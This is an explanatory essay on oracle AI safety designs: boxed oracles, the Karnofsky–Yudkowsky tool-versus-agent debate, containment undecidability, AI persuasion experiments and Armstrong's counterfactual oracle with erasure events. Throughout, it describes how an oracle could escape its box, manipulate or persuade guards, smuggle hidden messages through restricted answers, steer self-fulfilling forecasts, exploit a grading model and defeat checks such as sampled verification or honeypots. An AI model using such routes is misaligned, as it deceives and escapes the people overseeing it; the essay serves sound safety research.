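# Counterfactual and restricted oracle designs, and why interest in them faded

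## What an oracle AI is and how an answer can change the world

An oracle AI is an AI whose only permitted effect on the world is through its answers to questions. It has no robot arm, no bank account and no permission to send emails or run programs on other machines. An oracle changes the world only when somebody reads an answer and acts on it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and later writers have mostly kept to that definition. The name came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the *Oracle AI* reference entry on LessWrong, a forum with a lot of discussion about AI safety.

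Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a very capable oracle safe. A boxed oracle is physically and digitally isolated except for one channel that carries its answers out. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, and a low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list that people have judged safe in advance.

An oracle differs from an agent, which is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. An agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might reschedule operations, order supplies and hire nurses. An oracle could only estimate how long the list would be if the hospital opened a second operating theatre, and the managers would decide what to do. Most of an oracle's appeal is that every consequence has to pass through a person, who can stop and think. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) adds that researchers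 could use a very capable oracle to work on the unsolved problems of making agents safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that every oracle will turn out to be agent-like. According to LessWrong's summary of the argument, very few of the things a system might believe about a question are correct, so a system that reliably reaches correct beliefs must contain some process that selects them. The argument treats correct belief as that process's goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so a capable enough oracle might work out that it could answer better if it first turned the matter outside its box into computers, killing everyone.

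The argument is informal and relies on a large step, from selecting correct answers to acting on the world to get more of them. A pocket calculator also picks the right answer out of a great many wrong ones, and nobody expects it to try to acquire more computing hardware. Whether a system takes that step depends a good deal on how its makers built it and what they rewarded.

### Training, reward and episodes

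Engineers build modern AI systems by training them. The system produces an output, some procedure grades it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make the kinds of outputs that earned a high reward more likely. This repeats many times. Deployment comes afterwards, when people use the system to answer questions they care about. Training and deployment can overlap, because some systems keep learning from what happens after people start using them, and this overlap causes much of the trouble with oracles.

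An episode is one round of question, answer and reward. Reward is counted separately for each episode, so nothing that happens in Thursday's episode changes Wednesday's reward. A system is myopic if it pursues only the reward in the current episode, so the prospect of a better position next week does not affect its answer today.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains why episodic reward matters. If a system instead collected reward over a long run of questions, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless on their own but together lead its users to let it out. Episodic reward removes the incentive to do this. It does not quite guarantee myopia, because the reward scheme is part of the training procedure, and the trained system's goals, if it has any, could still extend beyond a single episode.

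### Grading a forecast

Many of the questions people most want to ask an oracle are about the future, so its makers need a way to grade forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows that an event has a probability of 0.7. Afterwards, the grader writes down 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, and a lower score is better.

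If the forecaster reports 0.7, the error is 0.3 (squared, 0.09) seven times in ten and 0.7 (squared, 0.49) the other three times. The expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the forecaster rounds up to 1, the error is 0 seven times in ten and 1 the other three, so the expected squared error rises to 0.30. In general, a report of *q* has an expected squared error of 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)², so reporting anything other than 0.7 makes the expected grade worse.

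A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. For example, suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and is graded on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

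The calculation holds the probability at 0.7 while the report varies, which assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. That assumption is safe for tomorrow's rain but false for many of the questions people would want to ask an oracle.

### When people read the forecast

Imagine a manufacturer that has to renew a large loan in the spring. If nobody publishes a forecast, it has a 30% chance of going bankrupt. But an oracle with an excellent record publishes a forecast that puts the chance at 90%. Investors read this and sell. The bank, which would probably have renewed the loan, declines to, and suppliers start asking for cash in advance. By May the chance of bankruptcy has risen to about 90%.

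The forecast was correct. If the oracle had said 30% and the bank had carried on as before, that forecast would have been correct too. The question had two accurate answers, and squared error gives a better score to the one that wrecks a company, because expected error is lower for near-certain events (0.09 against 0.21).

The story resembles one that the sociologist Merton (1948) told in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* about an imaginary bank. The Last National Bank is solvent one morning in 1932, when a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that sets off behaviour which makes it true. Oracle research uses the term a little more broadly, for a prediction that becomes true, or more likely, because people learn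 of it, whether or not it started out false. Merton thought the pattern was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also noticed that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. This should worry anyone who plans to grade an oracle automatically, because comparing forecasts with outcomes does not distinguish a forecast that was right all along from one that made itself true.

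Predictions can also make themselves false. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy". For example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and fill it up. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, describes how later authors often rediscovered or renamed Merton's idea, as Karl Popper did with his "Oedipus effect". Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for every case in which publishing a prediction changes what it predicts.

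Economists had been arguing about this since before Merton. Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, claimed in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would make the forecast wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

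The formal reply came from Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and separately that year from Herbert Simon, who was thinking about election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They distinguished, in effect, between private and published forecasts, and asked whether a published forecast could ever come true once people had reacted to it. An example from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how it can. In their toy economy, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle forecasts. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, then it makes 7.8 when the oracle forecasts 6, and 8.88 when the oracle forecasts 7.8, so both forecasts are wrong. But if the oracle forecasts 10.5, the company makes exactly 10.5. That figure is a self-consistent answer, meaning that it is still correct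 after people have read it and reacted. The 1954 papers proved that at least one such answer exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed bounds and varies continuously with the forecast.

This result was real but narrower than it sounds. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a fuller model of an economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 proofs also gave no method for finding the prediction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, provided efficient methods for forecasts that may include some randomness, but also showed that the resulting forecasts can pass every test of calibration perfectly while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

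A more awkward problem for oracles is that a question may have several self-consistent answers. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the reply. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 come true, and 0.8 also works, though precariously. Since each answer would be accurate, choosing between them requires some other criterion, which her question doesn't supply, and the choice affects her life. Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they hear. He objects to leaving the choice to the system, because a capable system could use it to steer towards outcomes it favours.

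### Escape, manipulation and prediction without intent

Three different things can go wrong with an oracle, and it is easy to run them together.

The most familiar risk is that the oracle escapes. Its isolation might have a flaw, such as a software bug, or the people in charge might be persuaded to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and that release brings the highest reward available. An intelligent system that chooses outputs by reward will then choose that one. They make this assumption deliberately pessimistic, reasoning that a scheme that works under it should also work in milder cases.

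Even a perfect box would not stop an oracle from manipulating its reader. The oracle could in principle use flattery, blackmail, bribes or a show of benevolence, or give advice whose side effects nobody notices until later. It might do this to be released, or just to get a better grade. It is hard to say how serious the danger is. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried, with surprising success, to talk another into letting it out, but these were games between volunteers. They also concede that nobody knows how easily answers alone can sway people, or what precautions users would take.

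An oracle can make self-fulfilling predictions even if its box is secure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when predictions affect outcomes, a system can predict well either by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means shifting the world to where it is easier to predict. A training procedure that grades published forecasts against what happened next rewards both alike. Some forecasts will happen to push events towards what they predicted and earn good grades as a result, so training will produce more forecasts like them. This can happen even if the system has no plan and no representation of its readers.

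*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle's incentives can work against the user on the questions that matter most. An oracle that is rewarded for being right, and has some freedom in how it words its answers, may well settle on wording that makes them come true. Someone who asks about future disasters wants a warning that people will heed, so that the disaster does not happen. Ordinary grading would count that warning as a bad forecast.

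These problems need different remedies. Better isolation makes escape harder but does nothing for the manufacturer with the loan. A short list of permitted answers leaves little room for persuasion, but the list would include "bankrupt", and that word alone is enough to start a run. The counterfactual oracle is meant to change the incentive itself. It is rewarded only during erasure events, which are rare, random occasions when a mechanism hides the answer from people and grades it automatically, so its reward never depends on how a reader reacts.

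On paper that looks like a neat solution to a problem that had bothered social scientists since the 1920s. Yet the AI systems that companies went on to build and sell are not counterfactual oracles, and many are agents. The idea did not vanish, though. Heitzig's June 2026 paper addresses Scientist AI, a current research programme that has taken up counterfactual questions again. The question is how far interest in these designs faded, and why. The reasoning behind them may have been flawed, so that even a perfect version would be unsafe or useless. They may have been sound but impossible to build with the methods available. Or interest may have faded for reasons that had little to do with whether the designs worked.

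## Boxed oracles, up to 2017

Isolation was the earliest of these designs, and the researchers who worked it out in most detail also found most of its faults. The idea is to keep a machine that might do harm where it can't reach anything. This was already familiar by 2002, the year of the role-playing experiments mentioned earlier. Yudkowsky played the boxed AI in those experiments and won his release in three of five attempts, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

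The boxed oracle is a compromise between usefulness and isolation. A perfectly isolated AI would be useless because it couldn't tell anyone how to cure a disease, for example, but an AI's answers tend to affect the people who read them. The philosopher David Chalmers considered an AI in a simulated world that lets no information out, and judged that such a system "is impossible, or at least pointless", a remark quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

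The best argument for accepting the compromise comes from *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which concludes that a safe oracle needs a far shorter specification than a safe agent, and so should be far easier to build. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want different values in an AI that acted on its own, but they would all mean much the same thing by a safe oracle, which is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The argument assumes that "stay in the box" is itself easy to specify, which turned out to be doubtful.

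### The box and its weak points

The paper is a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, the 2012 study by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and covers the same precautions. In the basic set-up, people type questions and read typed answers, and the machine has no limbs and controls few or no moving parts. It might sit inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) filled with inert gas, in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a guard can set off. Simple physical barriers are better than sophisticated ones, because a very capable system might hack an electronic lock but has no physical means of breaking through a wall.

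The companion paper says that physical confinement is well understood and that more research on it would probably add little. But confinement does nothing to prevent manipulation, and it doesn't help if the oracle becomes so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off.

Another precaution is to restrict the oracle's output. If it can only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries about 1.6 bits of information, so persuading anyone would be slow. But a hundred such answers carry about 158 bits, enough for a hidden message of just over thirty letters. Restoring the machine to the same starting state after every question makes this harder, because it can't remember how much of the message it has already sent. Neither measure prevents harm that comes from what the answers mean. For example, a series of yes-or-no answers about which research to fund could push a society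 in a direction that nobody chose.

Restricting what the oracle is told works less well. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered which questions might be safe to ask, but even a harmless-looking question reveals some information. Someone who asks why a certain alloy cracks at low temperatures reveals a good deal about what they are building. The companion paper points out that people can't tell how much a far cleverer system would infer from a question, so they wouldn't know when they had told it too much. It also suggests that running the oracle inside several layers of simulated computers would help mainly with a highly technical system that answers highly technical questions.

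Checking the answers looks more promising. The operators ask only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, wait for the answers, and then verify a random sample. They have to choose the sample afterwards because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might answer those differently. If a thousand randomly chosen answers are all right, the error rate is very probably below 0.3%. But if one answer in a million is a trap, a sample of a thousand has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. The method also excludes questions that people could never answer on their own, and answering those is one of the best reasons to want an oracle.

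The operators could also leave something tempting, such as spare computing power, somewhere the oracle has been told not to go. This might expose a bad system early in development, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap. Or they could put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one. How much protection this gives depends on how different the oracles are, and on whether they can guess one another's aims.

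According to the companion paper, the oracle's motivation has the most room for improvement. Programmers can shape it through training or by writing down explicit rules or goals. Training a system to behave well is much easier than writing a goal that would make it do so, but a written goal is much easier to check than the result of training. Written rules are also hard to get right because their terms have to be defined. To tell an oracle to stay in its box, the programmers have to define "the oracle", which presumably covers the hardware, copies of the code, slightly altered copies, and any group of programs that together do the same job. They also have to define time, because a system that could redefine its own clock could get round any rule that mentions duration.

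LessWrong's summary of the 2012 paper also mentions utility indifference, which means adjusting a system's goals so that it neither gains nor loses from a particular event, such as being switched off. The counterfactual oracle, proposed in 2017, likewise changes the system's incentives.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They favoured combining many precautions, which makes sense when the precautions fail for different reasons. But many of these precautions share the weakness that a person still reads the answer and acts on it.

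### Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether a safe AI needed a box at all. GiveWell had decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on giving powerful AI goals that match what humans want. Among other complaints, Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent.

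Karnofsky described a tool as a program that works out which action would score best on some measure, then shows the user the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out the action. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the code that acts. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

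He insisted that this differed from the oracle of the 2012 paper, which he read as an agent that people had confined and hoped to control by force. A tool in his sense wants nothing, so it has no reason to trick anybody. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but the user would see the reasoning and could reject it. He thought people should expect very capable AI to work this way, since nearly all existing software could work this way. He also thought a powerful tool might do more to make agents safe than any theory worked out beforehand. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody launched an all-powerful agent based on such a theory, even one that a hundred leading experts had checked.

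Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard in conversation. One was that a self-improving AI must become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Another was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. A third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

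*Tools versus agents*, another response to his post, describes an AI that must "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would list both for a reader to judge. The reader could then reject the first plan, which works well when a bad plan is easy to recognize.

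Yudkowsky replied within a few months, concentrating on plans that a reader can't judge. He allowed that tools might be the right approach, but thought that "show the user the best action" hid most of the difficulty. A route planner has a fixed map and a known distance or travel time for each stretch of road. A machine that has to cure cancer can't score every possible action, so it needs a clever search and will return whichever good plan that search happens to find. He compared this to the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about thirty years, and had to invent programs along the way, to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid humanity on problems like that would have to do original research and write its own software.

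A tool AI would have to explain its recommendations. A full explanation of a single pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The obvious fix is to have the machine search for the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, but it would then be choosing words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die soon, and the forecast comes true because reading it drives him to suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

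Yudkowsky also denied that software normally offers suggestions. Computers allocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because human approval is slow or adds too little. The same consideration later drew companies towards agents. He rejected the charge that tools had been neglected, noting that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading figures in AI had not settled on them as the obvious answer either. He added that building a safe tool would require nearly the same specialists as building a safe agent.

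Karnofsky answered in the comments that Google Maps doesn't "think" the way he does either, yet its display makes the results clear to him. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won a million-dollar Netflix competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to work out why it made a given prediction.

Much of their disagreement depends on how the machine chooses its explanation. If it fills in a fixed display, as map software does, Karnofsky is right that nothing in the program pushes it to mislead, though the display may not help much with a plan that took a thousand pages of new biology to find. If it searches for wording that will have a certain effect on the reader, it has some of an agent's dangers even without any code for taking actions. Ordinary programmers could build the first kind, but the second is closer to what people would want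 from a superintelligent adviser. About eleven years later, participants in a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, still disagreed about who had been right. One thought the AI systems of the day fitted Karnofsky's view, and another thought development was heading towards the agents the institute had feared.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with tools, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without orders. Boxing suits an oracle best, because an oracle needs only a channel for its answers. It partly suits a genie but doesn't suit a sovereign, which has to act in the world. An oracle can also work with a poorer understanding of what people want. People could use even an untrustworthy oracle for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check,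 such as mathematical proofs.

However, Bostrom noted that an oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions and offers little protection if they ask foolish or malicious ones. He was closer to Yudkowsky on tools, arguing that a powerful enough search for a plan that meets some formal criterion may find one that meets it in a way nobody intended. The search process might also start doing its own planning.

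### Is containment undecidable?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) went further than these critics, arguing in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that the limits of computing make it impossible, in principle, to contain a superintelligence.

Their proof builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can take any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and input and always report correctly whether running it will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. Running T by itself harms nobody, so the new program causes harm exactly when T stops. Harm's output for the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem,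 which Turing showed to be impossible, so Harm can't exist.

The proof holds, but the title overstates the result. The proof rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it doesn't rule out reaching the right verdict on a particular one. *On Controllability of AI* likewise notes that the result covers only arbitrary programs. A program that prints "yes" and stops, for example, is obviously harmless. Programmers can't tell whether an arbitrary program will halt, but they can easily write one that must, for instance by adding a timer that shuts it down after an hour. Someone building a boxed oracle needs a verdict on only one machine, and can choose a design that is easy to check.

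Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of programs, and do so for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. But they think a superintelligence can't belong to such a class, because helping with epidemics or climate change would require powerful sensors, the state of the world as input and the ability to run any program. The theorem doesn't support this claim about what a useful AI would need.

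Their definition of containment is also strict. It requires a control strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it run. A cautious guard could instead refuse anything doubtful, which would also block some harmless runs. The proof even relies on isolation at one point, since it treats running T as harmless on the grounds that a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.

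Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how hard such verdicts are in practice. These are the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify them. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether about 40 programs with only five internal states would ever stop. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them in 2024, 35 years after the discovery of the program that turned out to be the five-state busy beaver. People can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but even very small cases may take decades, and an advanced AI is far more complicated than a five-state program.

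Boxes can also fail in practice. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached outside systems that year. These agents had tools and could take actions, so the failures are evidence about containment, not about the danger of answering questions.

### Can words alone move people?

In 2012, the fear that an oracle might persuade people to release it rested on role-play and intuition. Researchers have since tested how well AI persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.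 A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The strongest group of human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

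The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching. This result, the most useful one for boxed oracles, supports the old advice to restrict an oracle's output, at least against this kind of persuasion. But these limits only brought the AI down to the level of some of the best debaters in the world, who were themselves quite persuasive.

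Among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also paid volunteers giving opinions on policy, and changing such an opinion is very different from persuading a trained guard to release a dangerous machine. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, which nobody would give an oracle. However, a guard needs to give in only once, so the fading matters less than it would in an election.

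Checking an oracle's answers for accuracy wouldn't remove the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people were largely unable to tell them apart. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold. The chatbot still changed people's minds, though less when the researchers disclosed that it was trying to persuade.

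## The counterfactual oracle, 2017 to 2021

Most precautions around a boxed oracle try to limit the damage it can do without changing its incentives. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) instead proposes an oracle that gains nothing by manipulating anyone. The paper, another version of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, starts by restating the problem as one from cryptography.

A user called Alice questions an oracle in a perfectly sealed box. Some argument would persuade her to open the box, and a longer answer gives the oracle more room to make it. Such an argument is hard to model, so Armstrong replaced it with a secret key of unknown length. He also added an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees everything Alice sees and represents Alice as she would be after hearing the argument. He assumed that the oracle receives the highest possible reward if Eve ever learns the key.

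This is the pessimistic assumption described earlier, that some answer always leads to escape. Armstrong calls it an "omnipotence test". A design passes if it stays safe no matter how capable the oracle becomes.

### One episode, step by step

An episode starts when Alice submits her question as a quantity, *F*, that will have a definite value later, such as a company's profit this year. The oracle computes an answer, *o*, which stays inside the box for now. A random draw then determines whether an erasure event happens.

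Erasure has a low probability. When it doesn't happen, the oracle immediately receives a reward of zero and the episode ends. Alice reads the answer only after that. Eve reads it too, but even if it contains the key, the oracle can no longer earn any reward from this episode.

When erasure happens, no one, including Alice, sees the answer. An automatic system stores *o* and tracks *F* through a source that Alice chose beforehand, such as the company's published accounts. Once the figure is available, the system compares it with the stored answer, rewards the oracle for accuracy and ends the episode.

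The oracle has to commit to an answer before it knows whether anyone will read it. If it knew that someone would, every answer would earn the same zero reward, and it would have no reason to prefer an honest one. Since it doesn't know, and its choice affects its reward only if nobody reads the answer, its best policy is to answer every question as though nobody will.

For the manufacturer with a loan to renew, a counterfactual oracle would report 30%, the chance of bankruptcy if nobody published a forecast. Reporting 90% would bring the oracle no reward if investors read the forecast. If they didn't read it, the expected squared error would be 0.57, compared with 0.21 for reporting 30%.

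### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

Armstrong wrote the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule on which higher scores are better. He gave a recipe that produces such a rule from any smooth curve *g* that bends upwards everywhere:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

where g′(o) is the slope of the curve at *o*.

This rewards honesty because the oracle gets its highest expected score by reporting *m*, the expected value of *F*. The score is the height at *F* of the straight line that just touches the curve at *o*. Because the line is straight, the expected score is its height at *m*. A curve that bends upwards lies above any line that touches it, except at the point of contact. The line's height at *m* therefore can't exceed g(m), and it equals g(m) only if the line touches the curve at *m*, which happens when the oracle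 reports *m*.

With g(o) = o², for example, the score is F² − (F − o)². This is the negative squared error plus F², which the oracle can't influence as long as its answer stays hidden.

The full reward also includes the rounds in which Alice reads the answer. If P(E) is the probability of erasure, the expected reward for answering *o* is

P(E) × (expected score if erased) + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The second part is zero whatever the oracle answers. The first part is the expected score in the hidden world, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect which answer is best. In that world nobody has seen *o*, so *o* can't have changed *F*. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), where the outer E means "the expected value of" and the inner E is the erasure event. Proper scoring rules need the report not to affect the outcome, and this restores that condition. The best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), the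 expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer.

This result does not depend on the probability of erasure, so Alice can make that probability small and receive answers most of the time. However, the oracle learns only from erased episodes, so it learns more slowly when erasure is rare. If erasure happens once in a hundred rounds, ten thousand questions produce about a hundred grades.

The same reward works for more complicated questions. Alice can ask several at once and have the grader add up the scores. She can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, if the curve *g* rises as well as bending upwards. An honest report on an outcome with probability *p* has an expected score of g(p), which is larger for more likely outcomes, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely one.

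### The economy of 26 companies

Armstrong tested the training method on an imaginary economy of 26 companies, named A to Z. Average profit fell by one with each letter, from 23 for A to −2 for Z, and each company's actual profit varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The oracle was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. In each episode it forecast the profit of a randomly chosen company, and it learned only from the erased episodes.

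Under the rule described earlier, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of the original profit plus 60% of the forecast. For the company that would have made 6, a well-trained counterfactual oracle outputs 6. This is correct if the answer stays hidden, but if Alice reads it, the company makes 7.8, which is 1.8 more than forecast. The self-consistent answer, 10.5, would have been correct if published but 4.5 too high if hidden.

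The gap grows with the size of the company. If *b* is the profit without a forecast, the counterfactual answer is *b*, publishing that answer makes the profit 1.3*b*, and the self-consistent answer is 1.75*b*. Armstrong remarks that the oracle can never predict the profit correctly once its forecast is published, unless the profit is zero. That is true of an oracle that reports *b*, but one that reported 1.75*b* would be right.

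He plotted the average squared error against the number of erased episodes, with one curve for hidden forecasts and one for public forecasts. The public error started lower because publishing even a random forecast pulls the profit part of the way towards it. Training then reduced the hidden error, but the public error never fell below a certain level.

The economy's settings roughly determine the lowest error a network can achieve. Even a perfect network can't predict the random variation in profits, so its hidden squared error would be 1. Its public squared error, averaged over the 26 companies, would be about 15.5, nearly all of it due to the gap between *b* and 1.3*b*. An oracle that reported the self-consistent answers would have a public squared error of only 0.49, so anyone who compared the two oracles by their public records would choose it. But announcing its higher figure for company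 A would by itself raise that company's expected profit from 23 to about 40.

The choice of scoring rule also becomes dangerous when the graded forecasts are published. A counterfactual oracle can't affect F², so it gives the same answer whether its grader uses −(F − o)² or F² − (F − o)². But if Alice used the second rule to grade published forecasts for the company that would have made 6, the score would be 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², which keeps rising as the forecast rises. A forecast of 100 would produce a profit of 64.2 and miss by 35.8, yet score 2,840, while the accurate forecast of 10.5 would score about 110.

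The experiment is good evidence that training on erased episodes leads a network to estimate E(F | E). It doesn't test the safety claim, because a network this small couldn't persuade anyone, and the "public" that reacted to its forecasts was simulated with one line of arithmetic.

### What Alice can ask, and what she must not do

Automatic grading rules out many questions, because Alice has to define *F* completely in advance so that the grader can work out its value without her. Armstrong considered letting her supply part of the grade, but she would need great discipline to enter her judgements dispassionately and without knowing what the oracle had predicted. When he ran a competition in 2019 for good questions to put to an oracle, some entries were unsuitable, and he had to remind people that every question needs an automated way to check the answer.

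His announcement of the competition, *Contest*, includes a way to get advice on something that looks impossible to grade. A funder has a million possible projects on AI safety and wants to know which would do best. The funder commits to fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare their performance if the oracle's answer stays hidden. The oracle can then predict which team would most consistently beat a random rival. The arrangement costs money because the funder occasionally has to support two random teams.

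One entrant suggested asking the oracle for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period. If erasure happened, a machine learning model would compare the oracle's predicted posts with the ones that forum members actually voted to the top. The entrant warned that the oracle might write something that exploited a flaw in the grading model, in which case a cruder measure of similarity would be safer.

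Questions about the distant future are also hard to grade, because the oracle has to receive its reward before the episode ends. If the question were about the climate in 2060, the episode would have to last until 2060 unless the grader used an estimate.

After an erasure, Armstrong forbids Alice to ask again or try a second oracle until the outcome is known and the first oracle has been graded. This is because the first oracle predicts the world in which its answer is hidden, and Alice's behaviour is part of that world.

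In the toy economy, suppose Alice asks about the company that would have made 6, and after each erasure she asks another oracle until an answer gets through. The world in which one oracle's answer is hidden now contains a published forecast from another. If they all give the same answer *o*, the profit in that world is 4.2 + 0.6*o*, which equals *o* only when *o* is 10.5. The oracles therefore give the self-consistent answer again, even though each one earns reward only when its own answer is hidden.

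Training the oracle to assume that all its later answers will also be erased doesn't help much. If each round has a one in a hundred chance of erasure, the chance of five erasures in a row is one in ten billion, and it is hard to guess what a frustrated user would do after that. After an ordinary round, though, Alice can ask a follow-up question immediately, because the episode has already ended.

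Even when she follows all these rules, the answer describes a world in which she never saw it. Armstrong admitted in *Contest* that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us", and Heitzig later argued that it describes the wrong world.

### The twin diagram

In 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, expressed the argument in causal influence diagrams, which show events as circles, the system's decisions as squares and its reward as a diamond, with arrows from causes to effects. If a chain of arrows leads from an event to the reward, the system would gain from changing that event. If another chain leads from the system's decision to the event, the system can also change it. In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the oracle has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world.

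*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) has two diagrams of the counterfactual oracle, one for when Alice reads the answer and one for when she doesn't. If she reads it, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads from the world to the reward. If she doesn't, the oracle would still gain from influencing the world, but it has no way to do so because no arrow leads from the answer to the world.

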